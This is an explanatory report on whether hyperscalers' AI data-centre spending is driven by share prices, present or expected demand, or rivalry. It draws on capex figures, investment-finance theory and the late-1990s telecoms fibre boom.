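# Is spending on AI infrastructure driven by share prices or by demand?

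## The claim, the spending figures and the rival explanations

AI infrastructure consists of data centres, the specialised chips inside them, and the network and power equipment the chips need. Companies use it to train AI models and run them for customers. The largest builders are four American firms: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram). Analysts call such firms hyperscalers because they run computing at the largest scale. Together, the four spent about $416 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. By October 2026, their forecasts for 2026 totalled between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) by Charles Fitzgerald, an investor who has tracked this spending for a decade on the blog Platformonomics.

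One view is that the stock market is part of the reason the firms spend so much. Investors reward companies that announce big AI plans, a high share price makes money cheap to raise, and some companies pay for computing with shares. The more conventional view is that customers want the computing, or soon will. A third is that each firm builds because the others do. A company can have more orders than it can fill and also care about its share price, so the useful question is how much of the spending each explanation accounts for.

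### Five terms from company accounts

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets that last for years, such as buildings and servers. Wages and electricity are running costs and do not count. The company pays for the asset at once but spreads the cost against profit over the asset's life, which is called depreciation. Alphabet depreciates most of its servers over six years. A firm that buys $6 billion of such servers spends $6 billion of cash now and deducts $1 billion from profit in each of the next six years. Profits can therefore look healthy for some time after the cash has been spent.

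Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capital expenditure. In its February results, Amazon (2026) reported $139.5 billion of operating cash flow for 2025 but only $11.2 billion of free cash flow.

Guidance is a company's public, non-binding forecast of its own spending or results. In October 2024 Amazon forecast capex of $75 billion for the year. It spent $83.9 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025).

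Valuation is the price that investors put on a company, often stated as a multiple of its yearly profit. The higher the multiple, the less it costs the company's existing owners to raise money by selling shares. If a company raises $10 billion from investors who pay 25 times profit, its existing owners give up a claim on $400 million of profit a year, compared with $1 billion a year if investors pay only 10 times profit.

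Backlog, which company accounts list as "remaining performance obligations", is the value of signed contracts that the company has not yet delivered or billed. Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion at the end of September 2026, up 73% in a year, according to the Chinese business reporter 王 (2026) in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. A backlog is better evidence of demand than a forecast, but its reliability depends on the customers' ability to pay.

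### What the four firms have spent

The yearly figures below come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2023), its 2024 and 2025 editions, and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The 2026 rows give company guidance collected by Fitzgerald, except for the January figure for Microsoft, which is Fitzgerald's estimate because Microsoft gave no forecast for the calendar year. The last row gives the consensus of analysts' forecasts that the investment bank Jefferies published on 5 November 2026, as reported by the Chinese finance site 金融界 in *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026).

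| Capex, $ billion | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 67.5 | 31.5 | 28.4 | 32.0 | 159 |
| 2023 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 41.2 | 28.1 | 155 |
| 2024 | 83.9 | 52.5 | 75.6 | 39.2 | 251 |
| 2025 | 134.7 | 91.5 | 118 | 72.2 | 416 |
| 2026, January guidance | 200 | 175–185 | 140+ | 115–135 | 640+ |
| 2026, July guidance | 220 | 195–205 | 175 | 130–145 | 720–745 |
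| 2026, October guidance | 220 | 195–205 | 170 | 135–145 | 720–740 |
| 2027, analysts' consensus | – | – | – | – | 1,040 |

Spending was flat in 2023, the first full year after the launch of ChatGPT, and Amazon and Meta cut theirs. It then grew by 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025, and the October guidance implies growth of roughly 75% in 2026. The four firms spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2023.

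A higher spending forecast during 2026 did not always mean more computing. When Amazon raised its forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, chief executive Andy Jassy attributed the increase to the cost of memory chips, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Alphabet raised its range that month mainly because suppliers were delivering capacity faster. Microsoft lowered its forecast from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July purely because of a bookkeeping change, explained below. It cut another $5 billion in October because outside providers of computing capacity were delivering late. The totals alone could therefore give the false impression that the boom levelled off over the summer.

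Forecasts for 2027 spending start at about $1 trillion and generally rise with the number of firms counted. Goldman Sachs strategists expected $1.2 trillion from five American firms, against a Wall Street consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية in *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). The credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings forecast more than $1.3 trillion from six firms, including Oracle and SpaceX, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*. The research firm TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion from nine firms, four of them Chinese, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Morgan Stanley expects about $1.6 trillion from eight firms, according to Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion*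 (2026).

Analysts have a poor record of forecasting this spending. Their consensus for 2027 has risen by an average of 183% across five companies since they first made it, against a typical revision of 33% over the past decade, according to Tiger Brokers' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026). Not all of them expect spending to keep rising. The consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, and Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause.

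### Why published totals differ

Published figures for Amazon's capital expenditure in 2025 include $128 billion, $132 billion and $134.7 billion, all of them correct under different definitions. The Associated Press reported $128 billion in D'Innocenzio (2026), *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. That figure matches the amount Amazon subtracts to calculate free cash flow, which is purchases of property and equipment less the proceeds of sales and incentives. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), by the economist Jessica Wachter and the investor Jonathan Wachter, gives $132 billion, the cash Amazon paid out before those deductions. Fitzgerald's $134.7 billion adds finance leases.

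A finance lease is a rental that covers so much of an asset's life that accountants treat it as a purchase on credit. An operating lease is an ordinary rental, and its cost goes into running expenses. In July 2026 Microsoft raised its estimate of how long its data centres last from 15 years to 25. A long lease then covered a smaller share of a building's life, so more of Microsoft's future leases became operating leases, which are not counted in capex. This took $15 billion off its capex forecast for 2026, although its building plans did not change.

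Most of the widest gap between published totals for 2025 also comes from Microsoft's figure. Bloomberg's count for the four firms, as given in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), was $359 billion, which is $57 billion below Fitzgerald's. Wachter and Wachter's figures for the same firms add up to almost the same total as Bloomberg's, and they put Microsoft at $65 billion, compared with Fitzgerald's $118 billion. Finance leases make up $29 billion of that difference. Much of the rest is probably because Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so a figure from its annual report misses the heavier spending of the following six months. The research institute Epoch AI also notes that Microsoft's headline number includes equipment it has received but not yet paid for, while Alphabet and Oracle report only cash. Spending has grown steeply however it is counted. Epoch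 AI used regulatory filings to recalculate five firms' spending on one basis and found growth of 72% a year between mid-2023 and the end of 2025.

The totals also depend on which firms are counted. In a Voronoi chart that includes Oracle, the 2025 total is $448 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a 2026 total of $828 billion, which includes SpaceX instead of Oracle and uses the top of every guidance range.

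CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* puts AI's share of the 2026 total at about 75%, or $450 billion. This is an estimate because the companies do not publish the split. Amazon comes closest to publishing it. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet, accounted for $96.5 billion of the company's $134.7 billion in spending in 2025. The rest included warehouses, robots and satellites.

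Some AI spending is never counted as capex. Microsoft rents computing from smaller providers such as CoreWeave and books the rent as a running cost. Meta moved a huge data centre in Louisiana into a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. According to remarks by Meta's finance chief, quoted in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), the construction cost no longer counts as Meta's capex, and Meta's 20% contribution appears under other investments. A firm that worries about how investors will read its capex can therefore report a smaller figure. This is evidence against a crude version of the share-price explanation, in which firms always want their capex to look as large as possible.

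### The fall in free cash flow

The four firms together had $209.1 billion left after capital expenditure in the twelve months to September 2025. That fell to $150.6 billion in the twelve months to June 2026 and to $62.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, a drop of 70% in a year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, they ran a combined deficit of about $26 billion. Amazon was $33.5 billion short, Alphabet $9.1 billion and Meta $2.1 billion, while Microsoft had a surplus of $18.6 billion.

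AI accounts for only part of this fall. Alphabet's quarter also included a $5.2 billion European fine and a build-up of inventory for the AI chips it has begun to sell. The companies are not about to run out of money either. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, pointed out that Meta alone holds more than $82 billion in cash and securities. But S&P Global Ratings expects the six firms it follows to show negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029. Companies also usually pay dividends and buy back their own shares out of free cash flow. Before most of the fall, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* noted that the five biggest spenders' capex, dividends and buybacks together already exceeded their projected cash flow.

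How firms pay for their data centres matters more to the argument about share prices than how much they spend. A firm that can cover the bill from this year's income does not depend on investors to fund it. In 2025 this was largely true of the four firms, and there was little evidence that cheap equity or cheap loans were paying for their data centres. By late 2026 three of them were spending more cash than they earned. They had started to depend on outside money, as only smaller builders had before, though from a far stronger financial position. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) concluded that investment relative to depreciation had passed its dot-com peak, but that the financing was not as fragile as it was then.

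### The claim, taken apart

The claim that share prices drive AI spending can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim that share prices drive AI spending can mean that firms build to lift their share price. If investors pay more for any company that announces a large AI plan, managers have a reason to announce one and carry it out, even when they doubt it will earn back its cost. Economists call this catering. Firms with plenty of cash can do it too, so it could apply to Microsoft as much as to a start-up. But it requires investors to like the spending, which is a difficulty for this explanation in 2026. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its spending guidance in July, and Meta's fell 7% after it raised the bottom of its spending range in October.

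It can also mean that high share prices make building cheap to fund. Managers may be sincere about future demand and still build more, or sooner, because investors will provide money on easy terms. The comparison of 25-times and 10-times multiples above shows the whole mechanism. Loans work in a similar way, since a company with a high market value looks like a safe borrower. But the cost of borrowing has been rising, and the Jefferies note reported that the extra interest lenders demand on corporate bonds had increased noticeably. Goldman Sachs argued, when cash was still plentiful, that investors' appetite or supply shortages would limit capex sooner than cash flow would. On that view, investors can limit spending, but whether they also drive it is a separate question, and much of the commentary confuses the two.

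Finally, it can mean that companies pay with shares directly. A chip maker can grant shares to a customer that orders its chips. A cloud company can give shares to a supplier or use them to buy a rival. The higher the share price, the more each share buys. These deals are few and large, so they are easier to examine than companies' motives.

### Three rival explanations

The present-demand explanation is that firms build because customers already want more computing than they can get. AWS sales grew 39.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest rate in nearly five years according to Amazon (2026). Jassy said in July that even $220 billion of spending would leave Amazon short of capacity in 2026 and probably in 2027. The insurer Allianz also judged, in *AI capex cycle*, that strong demand supported the spending. Executives defending such spending to shareholders have reason to overstate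 demand, but revenue and signed contracts are harder to exaggerate.

**Expected demand.** Data centres take years to plan and build, so firms have to spend ahead of their customers. Jassy told investors that AWS could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years and become a trillion-dollar business within five to ten. Wachter and Wachter tried to work out how large a boom managers must be expecting, using the spending itself. Before the boom, five firms (the four and Oracle) spent $155 billion a year. If that was just enough to replace assets that wear out at 25% a year, the firms owned about $620 billion of them. From 2024 to 2027 actual and forecast spending comes to $2,452 billion. Now suppose that the firms jump in the first year to a stock *m* times as large, and after that only replace what wears out:

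620 × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *m*] = 2,452

The first term is spending to replace what wears out in the old stock, the second is spending on the expansion, and the third is three years of replacement spending at the new size. The solution is *m* ≈ 2.7. In their model a firm's capital is proportional to its productivity, so managers are spending as if AI had made that sector about 2.7 times as productive.

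The calculation assumes that managers invest according to what they expect to earn. It would still give 2.7 if they had built the same data centres to please shareholders, so spending totals alone cannot show which motive drove the investment. Wachter and Wachter treat 2.7 as an upper bound on the true gain, because managers may be sharing in a bubble, may have bet on the wrong technology, or may be reacting to one another.

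**A race among firms.** Competition is a separate possible explanation for the spending. Each firm may believe that the industry as a whole is building too much and still find it rational to keep up, because being left without capacity would hurt it more than wasting some money. Such a firm responds more to its rivals' plans than to its own customers or shareholders.

### What each explanation predicts

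High share prices, growing orders and heavy spending have mostly risen together, so every explanation fits the boom. They come apart when something falls.

| Explanation | If share prices fall | If orders fall | Firms with and without their own cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building to lift the share price | Firms trim the plans that investors punish | Firms keep building while investors still cheer | Both kinds overbuild |
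| High prices make funding cheap | Firms that need outside money cut first and hardest | Building lasts as long as the funding does | A sharp difference: cash-rich firms carry on |
| Shares as payment | New deals shrink or stop | Deals paid in shares hold orders up for a time | Matters where the buyer lacks cash |
| Present demand | Little change while orders hold | Firms cut, after a delay | Little difference, if contracts let the poorer firms borrow |
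| Expected demand | Little change, unless managers take the fall as news about the future | One bad quarter changes little; a lasting slump does | Cash-rich firms can wait for revenue; others must persuade lenders |
| Race among firms | Firms carry on while rivals do | Firms carry on while rivals do, then cut together | Cash-rich firms stay in; poorer ones stretch or drop out |

When a supplier's shares help a customer buy the supplier's chips, the orders are not independent evidence of demand, because they depend on a high share price and will fall when it drops. Expected demand and the race with rivals are hard to separate as explanations, since under either one firms can spend far ahead of orders and ignore a bad month on the stock market. The best way to tell them apart is to watch how a firm responds when a rival changes its plans but the firm's own outlook stays the same. It also helps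 to look at any large company that has the cash to join the race but stays out.

The share-price column is hard to interpret because a share price is partly a forecast of demand. A fall in prices and a later cut in spending may both follow from the same bad news, with neither causing the other. The most informative episodes are those in which share prices and demand move in opposite directions, as in October 2026, when Alphabet's shares lost more than 12% in a day although its cloud revenue had doubled in a year.

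The timing of spending can also mislead. None of the explanations implies that capex will drop in the quarter after a crash, because the firms ordered most of this year's equipment long ago. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments. If a company changes its plans, the change will appear first in next year's guidance and in the contracts it declines to sign, well before its spending falls. A lower forecast may also reflect only a change in accounting, as with Microsoft's 25-year buildings.

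## How a share price can change what a company builds

Economists usually start with Tobin's *q*, a ratio named after James Tobin. It is the market value of a company's assets divided by what it would cost to replace them. If investors value a company at $150 billion, counting its debts, and rebuilding everything it owns would cost $100 billion, its *q* is 1.5. If new equipment is as valuable per dollar as the old, each extra dollar the company spends on building adds $1.50 to its market value, so it should build. If *q* is below 1, each extra dollar adds less than a dollar.

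Even a company with a very high *q* doesn't build everything at once, because hurrying is expensive. Suppliers charge more for early delivery, and good contractors are scarce. Economists call these adjustment costs, and they are the reason that building speeds up gradually as *q* rises. An economist at MIT, Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, writes the rule like this:

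yearly growth of capital = ψ × ln(*q*) − δ

Here δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and ψ measures how strongly companies respond to the price. Caballero's numerical example uses ψ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05. A company with a *q* of 1.13 then builds just enough to replace what wears out, and at a *q* of 1.5 its capital grows by 11% a year.

This can happen even when investors are right. If they correctly expect data centres to be very profitable, share prices rise, *q* rises and companies build. Managers can also learn from the price, since it combines the opinions of many people with money at stake. So a company that builds more when its shares go up may be making the right decision.

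The effect of a wrong share price on investment is hard to detect. Baker, Stein and Wurgler point out in *When Does the Market Matter?* (2003) that *q*, the ratio of a company's market value to the replacement cost of its assets, reflects real news about future profits as well as any pricing error, and that accountants measure replacement cost badly. The measurement problem is worse for technology companies. Much of what makes a software company valuable barely appears in its accounts, so its *q* looks high even if investors price it perfectly.

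### The case that the market is a sideshow

One way around the problem is to test whether share prices help predict investment after accounting for a company's profits and cash flow. If they don't, the market probably affects investment only by reflecting how the business is doing.

Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny ran this kind of test on individual companies in 1990. They concluded that the market might not be "a complete sideshow" but wasn't "very central" either. They also found little evidence that small companies, which rely more on outside money, follow share prices more closely than large ones. Olivier Blanchard, Changyong Rhee and Lawrence Summers reached a similar conclusion in 1993 using data for the whole economy. Robert Barro, however, found in 1990 that share prices kept a lot of predictive power for investment even after accounting for profits.

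Morck, Shleifer and Vishny's finding is good evidence that companies don't generally build whatever investors favour. But the finding is an average, so share prices could still strongly affect a few kinds of company while hardly affecting the rest. Company size may be a poor way to identify those companies.

### Companies that have to sell shares

Jeremy Stein's 1996 paper *Rational Capital Budgeting in an Irrational World* argues that when investors misprice a company's shares, what its managers should do depends on whether the company needs to sell shares and how long they can wait for the price to correct itself.

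Managers who can wait for the share price to correct should issue as many shares as they can when their company is overpriced, and put the money into something safe, such as government bonds. They still shouldn't build an unprofitable data centre, because a high share price doesn't make it more profitable. If the shares are underpriced and the company has plenty of cash, they can ignore the market and build what is worth building.

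The price changes what they build only if their shares are too cheap and they need to sell some to pay for the project. Baker and colleagues turned this into a simple formula. Suppose that a company's shares trade at a fraction *u* below their true worth and that lenders will pay for a fraction *D* of any new asset. Each dollar of building then has to create at least

1 + *u* × (1 − *D*)

dollars of value. With shares 30% too cheap and lenders covering half the cost, the company needs $1.15 of value for every dollar it spends. It will turn down a project that would return $1.10, although that project is worth doing.

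In this model, a high share price never causes overbuilding. It can only remove an obstacle to building what the company should have built anyway. The claim that cheap funding has produced too many data centres therefore needs a further assumption. Baker and colleagues mention that investors who buy new shares may insist that the company spend the money on something concrete instead of leaving it in bonds. That assumption seems reasonable for AI, where companies raise money specifically to build data centres.

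To test the theory, Baker and colleagues needed to identify equity-dependent companies, those that can carry out their plans only by selling shares. They used an index that scores a company higher if it has a lot of debt and lower if it has strong cash flow, large cash reserves or generous dividends. Their sample had 52,101 observations, each covering one listed company in one year between 1980 and 1999. They sorted the companies by score into five equal groups and measured how closely capital expenditure followed *q* in each group, after allowing for cash flow.

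A rise of 1 in *q* went with extra spending worth 1.2% of a company's assets in the least dependent group and 3.3% in the most dependent group. A typical swing in *q* (one standard deviation) moved spending in the most dependent group by about 3.1% of assets. This is a big effect, since the median company in the sample spent 6% of its assets a year. A typical swing in cash flow moved spending by only 1.7%.

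*q* isn't a measure of mispricing, and companies with little cash may simply respond more to good news. So Baker and colleagues ran a second test that used each share's return over the following three years. An overpriced share should do badly later, as investors discover their mistake. They found that heavy investment went with poor later returns, and more strongly among equity-dependent companies, as the theory predicts. Later returns are a noisy guide to past mispricing, because luck moves them too, but the rival explanations don't predict this pattern.

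In 2025 the four hyperscalers could pay for their data centres largely from their own cash flow, so this evidence suggests that their share prices should have had the least effect on what they built. Companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave need outside money, which makes them more like the group that responded most to share prices.

### Managers who care about today's price

The stock market can influence what a company builds even if the company has plenty of cash. Its managers may want a high share price now because they plan to sell shares of their own or answer to shareholders who plan to sell. That gives them a reason to cater to investors.

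Imagine a project that costs $10 billion. It is really worth $8 billion, but investors price it at $13 billion. The manager puts a weight *w* on today's price and 1 − *w* on true worth, and builds if

13*w* + 8(1 − *w*) > 10

This holds if *w* is above 0.4. A patient manager turns the project down, but an impatient one builds it and loses $2 billion of real value.

Now suppose the market falls and investors price the same project at $6 billion. Its price and its true worth are both below its cost, so no value of *w* justifies building, and a catering manager stops.

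Impatience can also stop good projects. Suppose a different project costs $10 billion and is worth $12 billion, but investors price it at only $6 billion. The manager builds if 6*w* + 12(1 − *w*) is more than 10, which means *w* must be below one third.

| Project costing $10 billion | True worth | Investors' price | A company with its own cash builds if | A company with no cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
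| Bad project in a boom | $8 billion | $13 billion | *w* is above 0.4 | Can raise the money |
| Same project after the market turns | $8 billion | $6 billion | Never | Can't raise the money |
| Good project that investors dislike | $12 billion | $6 billion | *w* is below one third | Can't raise the money |

The last column assumes that the company has to pay for the project by selling shares in it. In the boom, the founders can sell 77% of the project for $10 billion and keep 23%. Because the project is really worth $8 billion, the founders' share is worth about $1.8 billion, though they put in no money, and the new investors lose about $3.8 billion. The founders gain even if they are perfectly patient and know that the project is bad. A company that depends on investors can therefore overbuild just because those investors overvalue the project, while a company with its own cash overbuilds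 only if its managers are impatient.

What determines *w*? In 2009, Polk and Sapienza, in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, worked it out from how long shareholders keep their shares and how long a pricing error lasts. If shareholders sell at a rate *s* per year and the error fades at a rate *p* per year, then

*w* = *s* / (*s* + *p*)

If the error lasts two years on average, *p* is 0.5. If the typical shareholder also sells after three years, *s* is about 0.33 and *w* is 0.4, the break-even point for the bad project above. The manager builds the bad project if shareholders sell sooner than that.

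### How much catering economists have found

Polk and Sapienza looked for catering in 31,659 yearly observations of companies between 1963 and 2000. To spot overpriced shares, they compared the profits companies reported with the cash that came in. Some gap is normal, because accountants record a sale before the customer pays. But managers can widen the gap, for instance by booking sales early or writing off equipment slowly. Earlier studies had found that companies with unusually wide gaps tend to have poor share returns afterwards, which suggests investors had been paying too much for them.

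Companies with wider gaps invested more, even after Polk and Sapienza controlled for *q* and cash flow. A typical swing in the gap was associated with extra investment equal to about 2% of the company's capital, or 7% of what the average company invested. To separate catering from the funding route, they dropped every company that had raised money by selling shares. The effect persisted but fell to 5% of average investment.

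Several other results fit the theory. Companies that spent heavily on research, whose projects are harder for investors to value, showed an effect about twice as strong as those that spent little. The effect was about 50% stronger where investors traded the shares often. It was more than 70% stronger in 1998–2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, than over the whole period. However, the estimate for those years is too imprecise to be much use when companies that sold shares are excluded.

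Polk and Sapienza also found that companies which invested unusually heavily had lower share returns later, and that this pattern was stronger among companies with easy access to money. The pattern could arise without any mispricing, because a company whose investors accept a low return should invest more, and its shares will then earn a low return. Polk and Sapienza reply that this wouldn't explain why the pattern appears mainly in companies with heavy research spending and frequently traded shares. Their reply is fair, though they concede that no measure of mispricing can completely rule out the other explanation.

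These effects are modest. Robert Chirinko and Huntley Schaller estimated that even Japan's enormous share bubble of 1987–1989 raised business investment by only 6–9%. The four hyperscalers' spending grew by more than 60% in both 2024 and 2025. If AI companies responded to mispricing as the average company did in these studies, catering would explain only a small part of the boom. They might respond more than average, since they spend heavily on research and investors find AI projects hard to value. But their response would have to be many times the average to account for most of the growth.

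### Caballero's model: optimism that leaves capital behind

The discussion so far treats a wrong share price as a source of waste. Caballero asks what happens if overpriced shares pay for so much building that the building changes the economy. The argument is purely theoretical, and its numbers are illustrations, not fitted to data.

Normally, as companies buy more machines for the same number of workers, each extra machine earns less. But AI can do workers' tasks, so buying AI equipment is a bit like hiring. Companies can add AI and ordinary equipment together, and the return on capital stops falling until they run into limits, such as a shortage of data or power.

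Meanwhile, more of the economy's income goes to the people who own the capital. Caballero assumes that owners save more as they get richer and will accept a lower return on their savings. In the long run, the interest rate is

*R* = ρ / (1 + θ*W*)

where *W* is the owners' wealth, ρ is their impatience to consume and θ is how much they value wealth for its own sake. As wealth grows, the interest rate falls, and projects that used to be too expensive to hold become worth holding.

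Together, these two forces allow the economy to settle in either of two states. In Caballero's example, one state has 1.15 units of capital, no AI use and an interest rate of 3.0%, and the other has 1.53 units, a lot of AI use and an interest rate of 2.6%. Above a threshold of 1.28 units, correct share prices can move the economy up to the high-capital state. If θ were zero, the interest rate wouldn't fall as owners got richer, and the economy would normally have only one state to settle in.

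An economy can't increase its capital by a third overnight, and until it crosses the threshold, the share prices that would go with the high-capital state aren't justified. Caballero shows that if investors price shares correctly from the start, the economy stays where it is.

So investors must make a mistake. Suppose they overestimate the yearly return on capital by *x* percentage points. Share prices rise, which raises *q*, and companies build more. The mistake doesn't produce any extra output, so the owners of capital must consume less to pay for the building. In the example, *x* must be at least 0.29 points at the start for the high-capital path to look possible. Once companies begin using AI, this minimum falls as capital grows, reaching zero at the threshold.

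But investors gradually notice that the extra return isn't arriving. Their overestimate after *t* years is

*x*ₜ = *x*₀ / (1 + *h t*)

where *h* is how fast they learn. Caballero compares two cases that both start with an overestimate of 5 points. In one, *h* is 0.05 and the mistake takes 20 years to halve. Companies cross the threshold in time. In the other, *h* is 1, the mistake halves in a single year, and investors lose faith before companies have built enough.

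If the optimism lasts long enough, share prices still fall, but the capital remains and companies keep building until they reach the high-capital state. If it ends too early, prices crash. The data centres remain, but companies replace only some of what wears out, and the economy gradually returns to where it began.

Investors bear the cost in both cases because the returns they paid for never came. Wages never fall below their starting level and end up higher if the transition succeeds, although workers get a smaller share of total income. This assumes that companies add ordinary equipment alongside AI, so that workers always have at least as much to work with as before.

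### What changed between January and July

This July 2026 version of the paper differs from the one Caballero published in January, in which the optimism wasn't a mistake. In the January version, if everyone expected the boom to continue, share prices rose, companies built, and the resulting growth justified the prices. The danger was that people might lose confidence for any reason, in which case prices would crash and the crash would justify itself too. Caballero wrote that high valuations were "not a symptom of irrational exuberance".

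In the July version of the paper, Caballero argues that the valuations are too high and have to come down. The 13 May draft still had the January argument, and the 11 June draft had the new one. Anyone who cites the paper to show that AI share prices are justified is relying on the version Caballero has since replaced.

The July version also implies that a crash in AI shares wouldn't prove that companies had wasted the money. Strong AI revenue in 2030 wouldn't prove that investors had been right in 2025 either, since that revenue might exist partly because overpriced shares had paid for the data centres.

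### How plausible is the model?

This mechanism requires companies to respond strongly to share prices. In the July example, a rise of 0.1 in *q* makes companies invest an extra 3.4% of their capital each year. Polk and Sapienza's ordinary estimates imply only about 0.5%, but those estimates are too low if economists measure *q* badly. When Polk and Sapienza applied a statistical correction for this, the figure rose to about 5%. The July assumption is therefore reasonable. The January example implied a response of about 28%, far outside the range of 0.5% to 5%.

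A more serious worry is that both versions assume only 5% of capital wears out each year. Alphabet writes off most of its servers over six years, and Wachter and Wachter assumed that 25% wears out each year. In Caballero's model, the high-capital state exists only if AI equipment earns more than it costs to replace what wears out, which is much harder if companies have to replace a quarter of it every year. The fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s could sit unused for years until there was demand for it. AI chips don't last long enough for that, so the model probably fits the buildings and power connections better than the chips.

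## The telecoms boom of 1996 to 2001

In the late 1990s telephone companies built far more network than their customers used. Many of the builders were new firms with little income, so they relied on investors for money. Baker and colleagues would call them equity-dependent, and if share prices can make companies overbuild, they should have done so here. The boom is also over, so we can check how much the builders spent, how much of the network customers used and who ended up with the rest.

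### What the carriers built and who paid

The United States opened its telephone market to wider competition in 1996, as web browsers were bringing the public onto the internet. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and attributes it to changes in technology and regulation that made demand very hard to forecast. Dozens of new phone and data carriers raced established ones to lay optical fibre, glass strands that carry data as light. In the two years to June 2001, companies laid 100 million miles of it around the world and spent $35 billion on the networks, according to *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* (Deseret News).

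Global Crossing, which started in 1997 with a plan to lay cable between continents, had a market value of $47 billion by 1999, according to the investor John Mihaljevic. Winstar, which sold high-speed connections to businesses, raised money from a more typical mix of sources. By May 2000 it had raised almost $1 billion from selling shares, $1.6 billion from bonds and $1.15 billion from banks, according to Judge Sloviter's 2009 appeals court opinion in *In re Winstar Communications*. Shares supplied only about a quarter of the total, though a high share price also makes borrowing easier.

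### The hundred-day claim

Investors could justify such prices only if internet traffic was about to grow very rapidly. Many believed the claim that it was doubling every hundred days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year.

The claim came from UUNet, the internet subsidiary of the carrier WorldCom. In 1997 the software company Inktomi published a paper that quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell, and in April 1998 the US Commerce Department repeated the number (Odlyzko 2010, *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*). The Wall Street Journal reporter Dreazen checked the government reports that used it and found that WorldCom was their only source (*Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*). In autumn 2000 the head of the carrier Level 3 was still citing a similar figure to analysts as proof that fibre would run short.

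The claim was once true. Traffic grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, according to Coffman and Odlyzko's *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), and then went back to doubling about once a year. Both men worked at AT&T's research laboratories and published this well before the bust. The estimates below come from Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths*. The last column shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every three months from its 1994 level, as in the most common version of the claim.

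| December | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | If it had doubled every three months since 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | 16 |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 4,200 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 67,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 17 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 270 million |

The estimates after 1994 are rough because private operators did not disclose their traffic figures, but the gap is so large that precision hardly matters. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* divides the traffic that the claim implied for 2000 among 500 million users, which gives each about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems that ran at 28,000 bits a second at best, and used them for less than an hour a day.

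UUNet's executives had mostly been talking about capacity, and only on their own network, according to Odlyzko's 2010 messages to a network operators' mailing list. Even that is hard to believe. O'Dell said that capacity had to grow eightfold a year, and by early 2001 UUNet advertised enough fast line to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. Run eightfold growth backwards for six years and UUNet would have owned about one mile of such line in December 1994. (Odlyzko's slide says an eighth of a mile, because it counts a year too many.)

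Meanwhile the supply of capacity really did explode. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, estimates that long-distance fibre mileage grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. New equipment that sends many colours of light down one strand multiplied what each strand could carry by 100. Together that makes 500 times the potential capacity, against demand that grew about fourfold. Demand grew so much less than internet traffic because the internet was only 10% of long-distance bandwidth in 1997. Voice calls and private business lines had 45% each, and grew by 10% and 40% a year:

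0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ ≈ 4.0

If internet traffic had grown sixteenfold a year, as the claim implied, it would have grown more than 6,000 times in total. A manager who believed the claim would have thought an increase of 500 times far too small. So expected demand partly drove the telecoms boom, though the expectation was badly wrong, and share prices cannot explain all of the waste.

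### Why the figure survived

Many engineers knew at the time that the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of the mailing list what they had thought of it, and reported the replies in his *summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. People who had joined the business late or worked at small firms had often believed it, since their own traffic sometimes did grow that fast. Veterans at the big networks could see it was false from the traffic they exchanged with UUNet.

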